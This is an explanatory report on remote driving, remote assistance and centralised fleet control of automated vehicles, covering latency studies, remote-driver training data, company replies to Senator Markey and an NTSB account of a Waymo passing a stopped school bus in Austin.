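# Remote oversight and centralised control of autonomous vehicle fleets

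## What is the difference between driving a car remotely and controlling a fleet centrally?

Remote oversight means watching, helping or steering driverless vehicles from a distant office. Centralised fleet control means setting routes, service areas, permissions and software for many such vehicles at once. The same company usually does both, often from the same building, and the two are easily confused. A remote driver controls one vehicle and has a fraction of a second to act, while someone redrawing a service area affects the whole fleet and can take an hour over it.

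One company can also control a fleet centrally without anyone driving the vehicles remotely. The vehicles drive themselves, while the company decides everything else, including where they go, when they run, which streets they avoid and how their software responds to a cyclist.

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to make a documented case that their systems are safe.

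### What the vehicle does by itself

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineers' association SAE International wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Engineers usually call it J3016. It defines terms but sets no requirements, so a vehicle that fits one of its definitions is not necessarily safe or lawful.

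SAE International divides driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort means planning a trip, including whether, when and where to go and which route to take. Tactical effort means manoeuvring in traffic, such as choosing a lane or deciding to overtake. Operational effort means making split-second corrections to steering, braking and acceleration. European Union law, as quoted in the French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), puts the time scale of tactical functions in seconds and that of operational functions in milliseconds.

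The dynamic driving task consists of the tactical and operational work of driving, which covers steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights or horn. It does not include choosing the destination. An automated driving system (ADS) is the onboard hardware and software that can perform this entire task on a sustained basis. By definition, then, an ADS can do all of the driving without choosing where the vehicle goes.

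An ADS normally works only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its maker designed it for. SAE International's examples include a motorway in slow traffic and fair weather, and a military base in daylight at no more than 25 miles per hour. An ODD combines many conditions, and the system works as designed only while all of them hold. The limits generally depend on what the technology can do, but SAE International notes that they may also reflect revenue potential or a company's attitude to risk.

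SAE International grades automation from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation with no ODD limits). The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for remote oversight. At Level 3 the ADS drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request. At Level 4 the ADS doesn't need that person. If something fails, or the vehicle is about to leave its ODD, the ADS brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. This may mean stopping in the lane, pulling onto the shoulder or returning to the depot.

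If a vehicle relies even occasionally on a remote person to perform this fallback, SAE International classes it as Level 3, even if nobody is in the driver's seat. A "Level 4" label is therefore the manufacturer's claim that the vehicle does not rely on control-centre staff for the fallback. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, because the manufacturer assigns the level according to its design intention and no complete set of tests can establish it.

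### The forms of control, from milliseconds to months

**Remote driving** is the fastest form of remote intervention. A distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and can overrule the automated driving system (ADS). SAE International does not count this as driving automation, because a human is still driving, only from somewhere else. Some designs limit the remote driver's authority. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) describes "shared control", in which software on the vehicle checks each input and can override it, for instance by braking before a collision.

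In **remote assistance**, the ADS does the driving, and a remote person gives it information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that has stopped before a large object in its lane. The assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the ADS to proceed. In another example, the assistant supplies a new path around unannounced roadworks, and the ADS drives along it.

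Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, distinguish remote driving from remote assistance by where the operator's input enters the vehicle's software, rather than by the equipment on the operator's desk. They split the software into three stages. "Sense" turns camera and lidar data into a model of the surroundings, "Plan" chooses a manoeuvre, a path and a speed, and "Act" turns the plan into movements of the steering, throttle and brakes. An operator is driving if her input enters at Act, and assisting if it enters at Sense or Plan. She can therefore be assisting even when she turns a real steering wheel. For example, she might steer to show how she would pass a dark patch on the road, and the vehicle might use that only to work out whether the patch is an obstacle or a shadow.

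The test also explains why an assisted vehicle can reject advice, since advice that enters at Plan must still pass the vehicle's own checks. According to Shi and colleagues, German law builds on this by requiring the vehicle to verify a manoeuvre that the human supervisor proposes and decline it if it might put someone at risk. This protection can fail when an assistant declares an area drivable, because the ADS may then disregard an object it had correctly detected, making its collision avoidance unreliable. In that case Shi and colleagues require the assistant to keep watching.

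In **remote monitoring**, a person or program follows a vehicle's position, condition and camera pictures but does not intervene. Shi and colleagues do not treat it as a separate form of remote operation because, they argue, nobody can watch effectively without knowing what to watch for, which makes watching part of assisting or driving. It should still be a separate category for fleets, because it is how the office learns that something is wrong with several vehicles at once.

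**Dispatch and routing** happen over minutes. SAE International defines dispatching narrowly, as putting a vehicle into driverless service by engaging its ADS. One program can dispatch many vehicles, each of which then makes many trips through the day. Routing overlaps with assistance, because a new route can be either a business decision or a response to danger. The French Ministry for Transportation distinguishes the two by purpose and time. It counts an order to turn off at the next junction, perhaps a hundred metres ahead, to avoid a hazard as a safety function, but skipping a stop because nobody is waiting there as a commercial decision, along with most planning more than ten or twenty seconds ahead.

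**Service areas and permissions** change over minutes to days. The company decides where, when and in what weather its vehicles may operate. It marks the permitted streets with a geofence, a boundary on the digital map that a vehicle must stay inside or keep out of. These permissions can be much narrower than the operational design domain (ODD) but should not be wider, because makers design Level 4 systems to prevent operation outside their ODD.

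**Software and training data** are the slowest form of central control, taking days to months. The company collects recordings from its vehicles, trains and tests a new version of the ADS, and installs it across the fleet. This changes how every vehicle drives without anyone giving orders to vehicles on the road.

The table compares these forms using five tests. Its entries follow from the definitions and from how these systems are usually designed, but a company can build its system differently.

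| Form of control | Who performs the driving task? | How many vehicles does one decision reach? | How much delay does it tolerate? | Can the vehicle refuse? | What if the connection drops? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving (fractions of a second) | The remote driver | One | A fraction of a second | Partly, if on-board safeguards can override an input | The vehicle must stop itself |
| Remote assistance (seconds to minutes) | The ADS | Usually one | Seconds, or minutes if the vehicle is standing | Yes, the ADS checks the advice | The ADS carries on within its ODD, or stays stopped |
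| Remote monitoring (continuous) | The ADS | None directly | Seconds to minutes | There is no order to refuse | The office loses sight of the vehicle |
| Dispatch and routing (minutes) | The ADS | One per order, though a program can issue many | Minutes | Yes, if the trip would leave the ODD | The vehicle can finish its trip but gets no new one |
| Service areas and permissions (minutes to days) | The ADS | All vehicles in an area or fleet | Minutes to hours | Not a restriction; the ODD still limits an expansion | The last boundary received stays in force |
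| Software and training data (days to months) | The ADS | Every vehicle with that version | Days | Hardly, since the software sets the grounds for refusal | The old version keeps running and recordings wait |

A human performs the driving task only in the top row. Further down, decisions are slower and affect more vehicles, and each vehicle is less able to reject them. An ADS can reject a bad path from an assistant because it can compare the path with its own picture of the street. It can't check a new version of its own software in a comparable way, beyond confirming that the file is genuine and intact.

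A remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection has no driver and must stop at once. If a lost connection causes a self-driving vehicle in a centrally controlled fleet to miss a change to its service area, the vehicle doesn't detect this and keeps driving competently by an out-of-date rule.

"Autonomous" is a poor description of a fleet, and SAE International avoids the word for two reasons. A system that depends on outside parties for important functions is better described as cooperative, and even the most advanced automated driving system follows algorithms and its users' commands, so it does not govern itself. SAE International is equally wary of "control", which has different meanings in engineering, law and everyday speech, and advises anyone who uses the word to state who has authority over what. For example, a driverless taxi company could truthfully say that it controls nearly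 everything about its taxis except the dynamic driving task.

### One street, closed by a fire

Suppose the fire brigade closes a street because a block of flats is on fire. A company has two hundred Level 4 taxis in the city. One has just turned into the street, and a dozen more have routes through it.

When a firefighter runs out in front of the first taxi, the ADS brakes without any involvement from the office, where nobody could react fast enough to help. The French Ministry for Transportation says a person takes about one second on average to react to danger. At 30 kilometres per hour, a vehicle covers some eight metres in that time, and any network delay adds to the distance.

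The taxi now faces a fire engine across its lane and a hose on the road. Its ADS finds no acceptable path, so it stops the taxi and sends a request for help. Through the cameras, a remote assistant sees a firefighter waving traffic past on the left, and draws a path through the empty oncoming lane. The ADS checks the path and starts to follow it. If someone steps out, the ADS stops the taxi again, even if the assistant has approved the path. The firefighter influences the taxi only through the assistant, who remains solely in charge of the instruction, according to the French ministry's analysis.

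If the taxi can only get out by reversing over a kerb, the ADS will not plan that move. A remote driver can take over and back the taxi out if the company has remote driving. Otherwise, someone must come and move it. Hans and Walter think remote driving is generally better suited to such situations. At an accident, for example, the usual signs and markings may have to be ignored for a while, which a human driver understands at once. Hans and Walter call remote assistance "more of a last resort", partly because the vehicle must stop before anyone can help it. That reason is open to question, since the French ministry also allows for interventions while a vehicle is moving. Hans works for Vay, which provides remote driving, and the comparison is based on reasoning about use cases, not on road trials.

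Meanwhile, another employee monitoring the city map notices that a taxi has stood still for three minutes in a street where taxis do not usually stop. She does not move any vehicle herself, but she alerts the dispatch desk. The routing program sends the other dozen taxis round the block and changes the pick-up point for a passenger waiting outside the burning building to the next corner. Each of those taxis drives itself along its new route.

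A supervisor then draws a boundary around the street and marks it closed to all two hundred taxis, including those that had no reason to go there. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group whose definitions the French ministry reproduces, lists a temporarily closed zone after an emergency as an example of remote assistance. That is a fair description when the closure applies to one taxi, but here it is a rule for the whole fleet. A boundary around the wrong street would therefore divert every taxi in the fleet, not just the one that a badly drawn path would mislead. If the mobile network fails just before the closure is sent, taxis that have not received it may still turn towards the fire, where they again depend on their own sensors.

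The slowest response comes weeks later, when engineers label the hoses and hand signals in that evening's recordings and use them to train the next version of the ADS. This has the widest reach of all the decisions that followed from the fire, because once the company installs the new version, a taxi in another city may edge past a fire engine without sending a request to anyone.

### Why "teleoperation" does not settle the matter

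People who write about these systems often use "teleoperation" for some or all kinds of remote operation. SAE International avoids the word because the literature does not define it consistently, and FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), part of a European Union-funded glossary, repeats that warning. The French Ministry for Transportation uses it for every kind of remote interaction. Shi and colleagues treat it as a synonym for "remote operation", which they use for both assistance and driving, but they report that Bogdoll and colleagues equate teleoperation in the strict sense with remote driving alone. "Teleoperator" means the machine in robotics but the person in research on road vehicles.

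Alternative terms have not helped much. Shi and colleagues found "remote management" used in a paper before a United Nations working group to mean remote driving, assistance and monitoring. Bogdoll and colleagues use the same term for activities other than driving, namely dispatching and talking to passengers. The 5G Automotive Association, an industry body, uses "direct" and "indirect" control where SAE International uses "remote driving" and "remote assistance", and counts choosing a new route among the operator's tasks. SAE International excludes choosing destinations from assistance, even when the same person does both jobs. A standard for low-speed driverless vehicles in the catalogue of the British Standards Institution (BSI) uses "remote support" for monitoring, assistance and a very limited amount of remote driving.

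Some of these disagreements are only about names and could be resolved with a table of equivalent terms, but others change who counts as a driver. Under SAE International's definition, a remote driver can be inside the car, such as someone in the back seat who parks it by holding down a button on the key fob. BSI (2023), a vocabulary of driving terms, excludes that person because it requires the remote driver to be beyond line of sight. It also widens the term to include anyone who monitors the road with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention. The previous year's version followed SAE International much more closely. The change came from the Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform.

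An employee might watch a single taxi creep past the fire engine, with her finger on a button that stops it. Under BSI's definition she is driving, even if she never presses the button. Shi and colleagues would say she is assisting if the button tells the ADS to plan a stop, and driving if it works the brakes directly. SAE International's wording could support either answer, because watching the road is part of the dynamic driving task.

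Nearly all of this argument concerns one person and one vehicle, and the terms are most exact for that case. They are loosest for people who can redirect two hundred taxis. Shi and colleagues leave dispatching and fleet management out of their scheme, and the low-speed standard excludes strategic functions. SAE International defines dispatch and lists the activities in fleet operations, but it does not sort them by how many vehicles a decision affects or whether a vehicle can decline it.

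## How does remote driving work, and what limits it?

A remote driver sits at a desk with a steering wheel, pedals and several screens, and drives one car using video from its cameras. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) describes the workstation at Vay, whose car-sharing service uses remotely driven cars. The driver there has three screens and headphones that play street noise from microphones on the car. She does the same job as a driver in the car, but she sees the road after a delay, the car responds late to her controls, and she can't feel it move.

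### The control loop

Remote driving is a loop that runs many times a second. A camera on the car records a frame, and the on-board computer encodes (compresses) it to fit through a mobile connection. The network carries the frame to the office (the uplink), where another computer decodes it and shows it on a screen. The remote driver notices something, decides what to do and turns her wheel. Her station converts the movement into a command, the network carries the command back to the car (the downlink), and a motor turns the steering.

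The uplink carries far more data than the downlink because video takes much more data than commands. In *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, Neumeier (2019) allowed 3 megabits per second for the uplink and 0.25 for the downlink, with a steering command every 10 milliseconds.

Engineers call the delay from camera to screen "glass-to-glass" and the delay from the remote driver's steering wheel to the car's steering wheel "motion-to-motion". Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured both on a research car in Luxembourg. They fixed a motion sensor to each steering wheel and synchronised the clocks by GPS. When the car's wheel moved, a lamp lit up in front of the car's camera, and a light sensor on the remote driver's screen detected when the lamp appeared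 there. They took more than a hundred readings each on 4G and 5G, with the car parked. On 5G, the whole loop from the remote driver's wheel to the remote driver's screen took 499 ms on average.

| Step | Delay on 5G |
|---|---|
| Camera records the scene and delivers the frame | about 120 ms (estimated) |
| On-board computer prepares the frame for streaming | 39 ms |
| Uplink | 15 ms |
| Office computer processes the frame | 10 ms |
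| Screen shows it | 8 ms |
| Driver reacts | not included |
| Station reads the wheel and prepares the command | about 15 ms |
| Downlink | 10 ms |
| On-board computer processes the command | 10 ms |
| Steering motor turns the car's wheel | about 270 ms (estimated) |

The two trips through the network take about 25 ms, a twentieth of the total delay, so 5G made little difference. The median delay was 516 ms on 4G and 498 ms on 5G. The camera and the steering motor together account for almost 400 ms, so replacing them could shorten the delay far more than a faster network would. Provost and colleagues could not measure either part's delay directly and estimated both by subtracting everything else from the total.

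A car designed for remote driving might respond faster than this converted one. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) saw the same research car's steering lag by as much as 750 ms and considered the car safe only below 20 km/h. But long delays also occur without a mobile network. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) ran video through a single workstation in a driving simulator and still measured 413 ms between a turn of the wheel and its effect on the screen.

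*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) reports more hopeful results, but only for half of the loop, the video sent from the car to the driver. The tests took place in the MASA Living Lab, a district of Modena, Italy, with radio units along the roads. A car drove laps at an average of 30 km/h and sent every video packet twice, once over 5G and once over ITS-G5, a short-range radio standard for vehicles. The ITS-G5 copy arrived first in 96.7% of cases, but ITS-G5 coverage broke off abruptly away from the roadside units. 5G covered the whole route but often delivered only about 90% of packets in narrow streets and at complex junctions, where a driver most needs an uninterrupted picture.

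In the laboratory, Cauchi and colleagues measured a video delay of 150 to 160 ms from camera to screen. The network adds 2 to 3 ms with ITS-G5 or 18 to 20 ms with 5G, for a total of at most 180 ms. They conclude that this is fast enough for safe remote driving, but they did not time the commands or the steering. They also cite a usual target of 100 to 150 ms for end-to-end delay, which their video alone exceeds. If the car in Modena steered as slowly as the one in Luxembourg, its full loop would take between 450 and 490 ms.

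### How far the car travels in the meantime

The distance a car travels during the delay is its speed multiplied by the length of the delay. At 30 mph a car moves 13.4 metres per second, so it covers about 4.0 metres in a delay of 300 ms. At 10 mph it covers 1.3 metres, and at 65 mph it covers 8.7 metres. With the Luxembourg car's 500 ms delay, the distances are 2.2 metres at 10 mph, 6.7 metres at 30 mph and 14.5 metres at 65 mph.

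The driver's reaction time adds to the delay. At 30 mph, a car travels 6.7 metres during a 500 ms delay and another 13.4 metres during one second of reaction time, so it covers 20.1 metres before it begins to slow down.

The video delay and the command delay add up, because the driver sees the road late and her commands then take time to reach the car. If a dog runs into the road and the video takes 300 ms to arrive, the driver first sees the dog 300 ms after it appeared. If her command takes another 80 ms, the car responds 380 ms later than it would with her on board. A company that quotes only one of these delays understates how far the car travels before it responds.

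Most published figures are one-way delays. In 2026 the office of United States senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how long signals take to travel between their vehicles and their remote staff. It published the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The table below adds the delays in both directions and converts the total into metres travelled. Only Motional reported each direction separately, so the other rows assume that both delays are equal.

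| Company | Reported one-way delay | Both directions | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | 300 ms | 4.0 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | 500 ms | 6.7 m |
| May Mobility, average | 100–140 ms | 200–280 ms | 2.7–3.8 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 1,000 ms | 13.4 m |
| Motional | 300 ms up, 80 ms down | 380 ms | 5.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms | 5.4 m |
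| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 666 ms | 8.9 m |

The assumption of equal delays probably makes some rows too pessimistic. At Motional, video takes almost four times as long as commands, and if Nuro's 200 ms is for video, its commands may travel much faster. On the other hand, the companies may have left out delays from the camera, the screen or the steering motor, which caused most of the loop's delay in Luxembourg.

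The distances are also hypothetical. Nearly all of these companies told Markey's office that their remote staff only assist, so the automated driving system would brake for the dog itself. Markey's office acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

### Where the 300 ms limit comes from

Markey's office writes that research suggests a 300 ms delay can be dangerous in remote driving. The source is a simulator experiment that Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues published in 2019 as *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?* Neumeier reprinted it in his doctoral thesis, *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (2023).

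In one experiment, 28 people drove a simulated car using a steering wheel, pedals and three monitors. They steered through a slalom of pylons, followed a winding road and parked between other cars. The software delayed the picture and the commands by 0, 150 or 300 ms each, so the round-trip delay was 0, 300 or 600 ms, plus about 67 ms from the equipment itself.

The slalom was the hardest task. With a round-trip delay of 300 ms, participants drove it more slowly than without delay (a median of 17.9 km/h instead of 20.1) and turned the wheel further. At 600 ms, they also left the lane more often. On the winding road, participants braked harder at 300 ms, but the delay had no significant effect on how well they kept their lane. At 600 ms, they weaved more and slowed down. Neither delay had a significant effect on parking, which they did at about 4 km/h. Neumeier concludes that a round-trip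 delay below 300 ms is short enough for skilled and trained operators.

The 300 ms limit is therefore a round-trip figure, but Markey's office lists it alongside one-way figures. Two trips at Waymo's 150 ms would reach the limit, though readers might think 150 ms is only half of it. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues summarise the same experiment by its one-way values and report that 150 ms did not significantly impair driving. However, the slalom drivers did get worse in that condition, which had a round trip of 300 ms.

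The experiment by Neumeier and his colleagues suggests that delays of around 300 ms begin to harm precise steering at town speeds. They did not measure danger. The roads had no moving traffic or pedestrians, and the participants were not trained operators and had practised for 200 seconds at most. Their median speeds on the slalom and the winding road stayed below 40 km/h, so the results offer no guidance for motorways.

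Other experiments found that delay starts to impair performance in a similar range. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found that when operators controlled a small mobile robot, their speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms. Above 400 ms they stopped slowing down, but their accuracy kept getting worse. Some of the stricter limits are based on weaker evidence. Provost and colleagues cite research in which performance declined from 100 ms and became unacceptable after 500 ms, but that research was about multiplayer computer games.

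Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested delays beyond this range. Their 25 participants drove through situations in which an ADS might be unable to continue, including roadworks, a faulty level crossing and passengers stepping off a bus. The researchers added 100 or 300 ms to their simulator's existing delay of 413 ms, and varied the level of video compression. With the longer delay, participants corrected the steering more often but did not drive significantly slower. The crash rate was 2.29 times as high, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly lie between 0.69 and 7.55.

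Picture quality mattered in combination with delay. With 300 ms of added delay and video at 2,000 kilobits per second, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best condition. At 500 kilobits per second, the researchers could no longer show this. They also report that delay and poor video raised participants' heart rates, and they propose monitoring drivers' pulses for signs of overload. The heart-rate finding needs checking, because their results table shows heart rate and the time between heartbeats rising together, when one should fall as the other rises.

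### What remote drivers find difficult

Hans and Adamy used Vay's own data from Las Vegas to study how people cope with remote driving on real streets over months, which simulators cannot show. Between August 2023 and December 2024, 25 trainee remote drivers covered 14,292 kilometres with a safety driver in the car, who could take over by pressing a pedal or turning the wheel. The safety drivers stepped in 183 times because of the remote driver's mistake, or about once every 78 kilometres.

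Most of these mistakes were minor. In 104 cases the car would have made another road user react without an emergency manoeuvre, or would have committed a minor traffic violation, such as not stopping at a stop sign. Hans and Adamy saw a significant chance of minor damage to the car in one case, and a chance of significant damage in another. Typical errors were braking too late for a sign and reacting too late to other road users or obstacles.

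Interventions became much rarer over the trainees' first 400 kilometres, and their rate levelled off between 400 and 500. All the trainees had held a licence for at least two years, so ordinary driving experience evidently does not transfer completely to remote driving.

Braking remained the main difficulty. In a survey of 19 remote drivers, 11 named it as a challenge. A driver in a car can feel how sharply it is braking, but a remote driver has to judge this by eye from flat pictures, which make distances and speeds harder to estimate. Vay's screens therefore show acceleration and braking forces graphically. Experienced drivers also develop habits to compensate. One told Hans and Adamy about lifting off the accelerator a few metres before it seems necessary.

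Besides Hans's tie to Vay, the study has gaps that matter for safety. He and Adamy counted only the remote drivers' mistakes, not interventions after technical failures, so their figures don't measure how often the connection failed. They also didn't compare the remote drivers with learners or experienced drivers sitting in the same cars on the same streets.

The remote driver's view is also limited to what the cameras cover, and she cannot lean forward to look round a parked van. Neumeier and his colleagues cite research by Georg and colleagues in which virtual-reality headsets, a possible remedy, gave people a stronger sense of being there but did not make them drive better.

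A wider or sharper picture also needs more data. Neumeier tried to save data by blurring the less important parts of each frame, and viewers judged the results good enough for remote driving. In an earlier survey, he had asked people to rate clips of ten traffic scenes at different levels of compression. From their ratings he could derive a minimum data rate for every scene except a suburb on a rainy night and a motorway in the rain at dawn or dusk.

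### Unsteady delays and lost connections

A remote driver can learn to turn the wheel a little early if the delay is constant, but she cannot know how early to turn if it jumps between 100 and 500 ms. Several experiments had found changing delays harder to handle than constant ones, but Neumeier and his colleagues could not confirm this when they varied the round-trip delay between 0 and 500 ms from one stretch of road to the next. However, they had to compare results from two different roads, and they warn against relying on the comparison. The delay also stayed constant within each stretch, whereas the delay on a mobile network can change from one moment to the next.

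Those fluctuations may be a greater obstacle than the average delay. Neumeier measured networks over about 5,200 kilometres of driving in Germany and found that remote driving was possible in principle, but that the networks varied too much to rely on it at all times. He suggests restricting it to roads where measurements have shown a good connection, and lowering the speed as the delay grows. At half the speed, a car can tolerate twice the delay because it travels the same distance in that time.

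Predictive displays calculate where the car will be when the next command takes effect and draw that position over the delayed video, so that the driver can steer from there. Neumeier and his colleagues cite work by Chucholowski which found that such displays can help offset delay. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) describes a related design that uses a predicted path to guide the vehicle. The nine drivers who tested it had an average age of 22, and much of the other laboratory evidence also comes from young volunteers. Software can calculate the car's own movement over the next half second fairly easily, but it cannot show a child who has just stepped off the kerb and does not yet appear in the video.

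When the connection becomes too slow or fails, the car has to stop without help. Vay's system can start a manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition once the delay passes a set threshold, which Hans and Adamy do not disclose. Several robotaxi companies told Markey's office that their vehicles typically pull over if they cannot reach remote staff in time. Pulling over requires an ADS that can find a suitable place and drive there. A car without one can do little more than brake roughly where it is, even in the middle of a junction.

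A low threshold causes many needless stops, some in front of traffic that does not expect them, but a high one lets the car travel further without a driver. A car at 35 mph that waits half a second before treating the connection as lost covers 7.8 metres in that time, and firm braking at 5 metres per second squared takes about another 24 metres.

### Remote driving on public roads

Tesla and Vay use remote driving differently, within the limits of local law. In a March 2026 letter, Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can take control of a robotaxi and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). At that speed, a car travels only 4.5 metres even during a one-second delay, and the limit is close to the 20 km/h that Testouri and colleagues considered safe for their car. That is fast enough to clear a junction or reverse out of a blocked street, but hardly to complete a passenger's trip.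 Tesla did not disclose its delays or how often its staff intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate how far its cars travel during a delay or how much they depend on remote drivers.

Vay normally moves its cars through cities by remote driving, and some of the trips that Hans and Adamy analysed in Las Vegas had nobody on board. As of early 2025, the company also operated in Hamburg and Berlin. The Las Vegas study was limited to streets with a speed limit of 35 mph or less, in daylight, with a stable connection and no rain, snow or ice. Trainees learned which parts of the city had weak reception. They averaged about 22 km/h, and each moving car needed one driver's full attention.

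## What does a remote assistant do, and who is driving meanwhile?

A remote assistant works at a screen, usually without a steering wheel or pedals. She helps one vehicle for a few seconds or minutes while its automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving, then takes the next request. Some requests are about whether it is safe or lawful to drive on, and the ADS may be unable to detect a wrong answer.

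### One request from start to finish

*Fleet response*, which the robotaxi company Waymo published in 2024, gives the example of a car approaching roadworks where an unusual pattern of cones makes it unclear which lane is closed. The ADS sends a request for help and keeps control of the car while it waits.

Companies differ in when their vehicles request assistance. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's driverless lorries send a request when a situation calls for human judgement, such as an unusual road closure. The letter is one of seven that companies wrote to Senator Markey in February and March 2026. At May Mobility, assistants approve manoeuvres that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. Motional's ADS typically stops the vehicle first and sends a proposed plan with the request. Waymo writes in its letter that its ADS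 also requests context when it could confidently proceed without it.

Remote assistance depends on the ADS detecting when it is unsure. If it confidently misreads the cones, it sends no request and drives into the closed lane. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, identified this as the way assistance could become a safety problem.

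Waymo's software passes the request to an available assistant certified for that type of question. The simplest requests are to check whether the car is occupied or dirty, and the hardest are to provide a path around an obstacle. The assistant sees live feeds from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the ADS has detected, and can rewind the recordings. Zoox's assistants can also see the ADS's planned next move.

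For the cones, the assistant only has to say which lane they close. In other cases she can ask the ADS to use a particular lane, or draw a path for it. Waymo shows a robotaxi meeting a truck in a narrow, blocked street. The ADS normally keeps out of private driveways, but an assistant guides it into one so that the truck can get through. Motional's assistants mostly approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area. Tesla's assistants can also nudge a car forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, restart its systems or change its destination. Tesla separately permits remote driving at low speed.

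The ADS then compares the reply with what its sensors detect. May Mobility's ADS can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. An answer takes seconds on average, and according to Waymo, the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before the assistant answers.

If no remote assistant answers, Aurora's automated driving system should pull off the motorway by itself. If the assistant's answer doesn't help, Waymo and Motional can send staff to the vehicle.

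Waymo leaves serious events to a separate Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, collect data for reports to regulators and arrange towing. They also have a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained member can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph (3 km/h) and fixed steering angles until it is out of the lane. Waymo wrote in February 2026 that nobody had used this tool outside training.

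Waymo does not count the prompt as remote driving. Under the test that Shi and colleagues propose, the prompt would count as assistance if the ADS plans the movement, and as driving if the prompt goes straight to the motor and steering. Waymo does not specify in its description which of these happens.

### What the companies told Senator Markey, and what they withheld

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles use remote assistance, per mile or per trip, and what share of these sessions changes the vehicle's driving plan. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff help, his office reports.

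Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests reveals little about its ADS, which resolves most of them without human help. May Mobility objected that the numbers could mislead because companies have no standard way of counting. These are fair reasons for not ranking companies by requests per mile, but weaker reasons for withholding the share of sessions in which a human answer changed the plan, because that figure would exclude requests the ADS resolved without help.

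Motional disclosed a little more than the others. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions were about unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026 that share had fallen to about 6%, which Motional attributes to better lane changes and avoidance, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions also fell.

Publishing the rates could also do harm. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), Koopman warns that pressure to keep requests low works against safety, because a company can improve its figures by making the ADS request help less often, even when it should.

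Waymo is the only one of the seven with assistants abroad. About half of those on duty work in two cities in the Philippines, where contractors oversee them with direct supervision from Waymo. The assistants there need a Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English, and Waymo trains them in local road rules. They do not need a US licence, but every assistant at the other companies has one, except a few people at Motional who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability.

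Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one, because traffic rules differ between countries, and that foreign laws may apply to the data. Miller (2026), who defends remote assistance in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, thinks a vehicle that asks for help is well designed, but he accepts that working across borders makes accountability and oversight harder. Neither Markey's report nor Waymo's letter compares error rates by location, so they don't show whether assistants in the Philippines make more mistakes.

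When Senator Markey published his findings on 31 March 2026, he urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to investigate how companies use remote assistants. His office announced at the same time that he was working on a bill (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### The school bus in Austin

The most thoroughly documented wrong answer by a remote assistant came from Michigan. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, describes it in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

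At about 7:55 on the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider. The bus was flashing its red lights and had swung out the two stop signs on its side. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and remain stopped.

An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then overtook the bus. The Waymo's ADS sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past in the lane beside the Waymo before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while its stop signs were still out, and the car behind did the same. There was no crash.

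The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its account does not explain why the assistant answered "No", what she could see or how long she looked. Markey's office asks whether she had a US licence and whether a slow connection gave her outdated information, but neither is a likely explanation. The Waymo staff without US licences work abroad. The stop signs were out before the question and after the answer, so a delay of a fraction of a second is unlikely to have hidden them.

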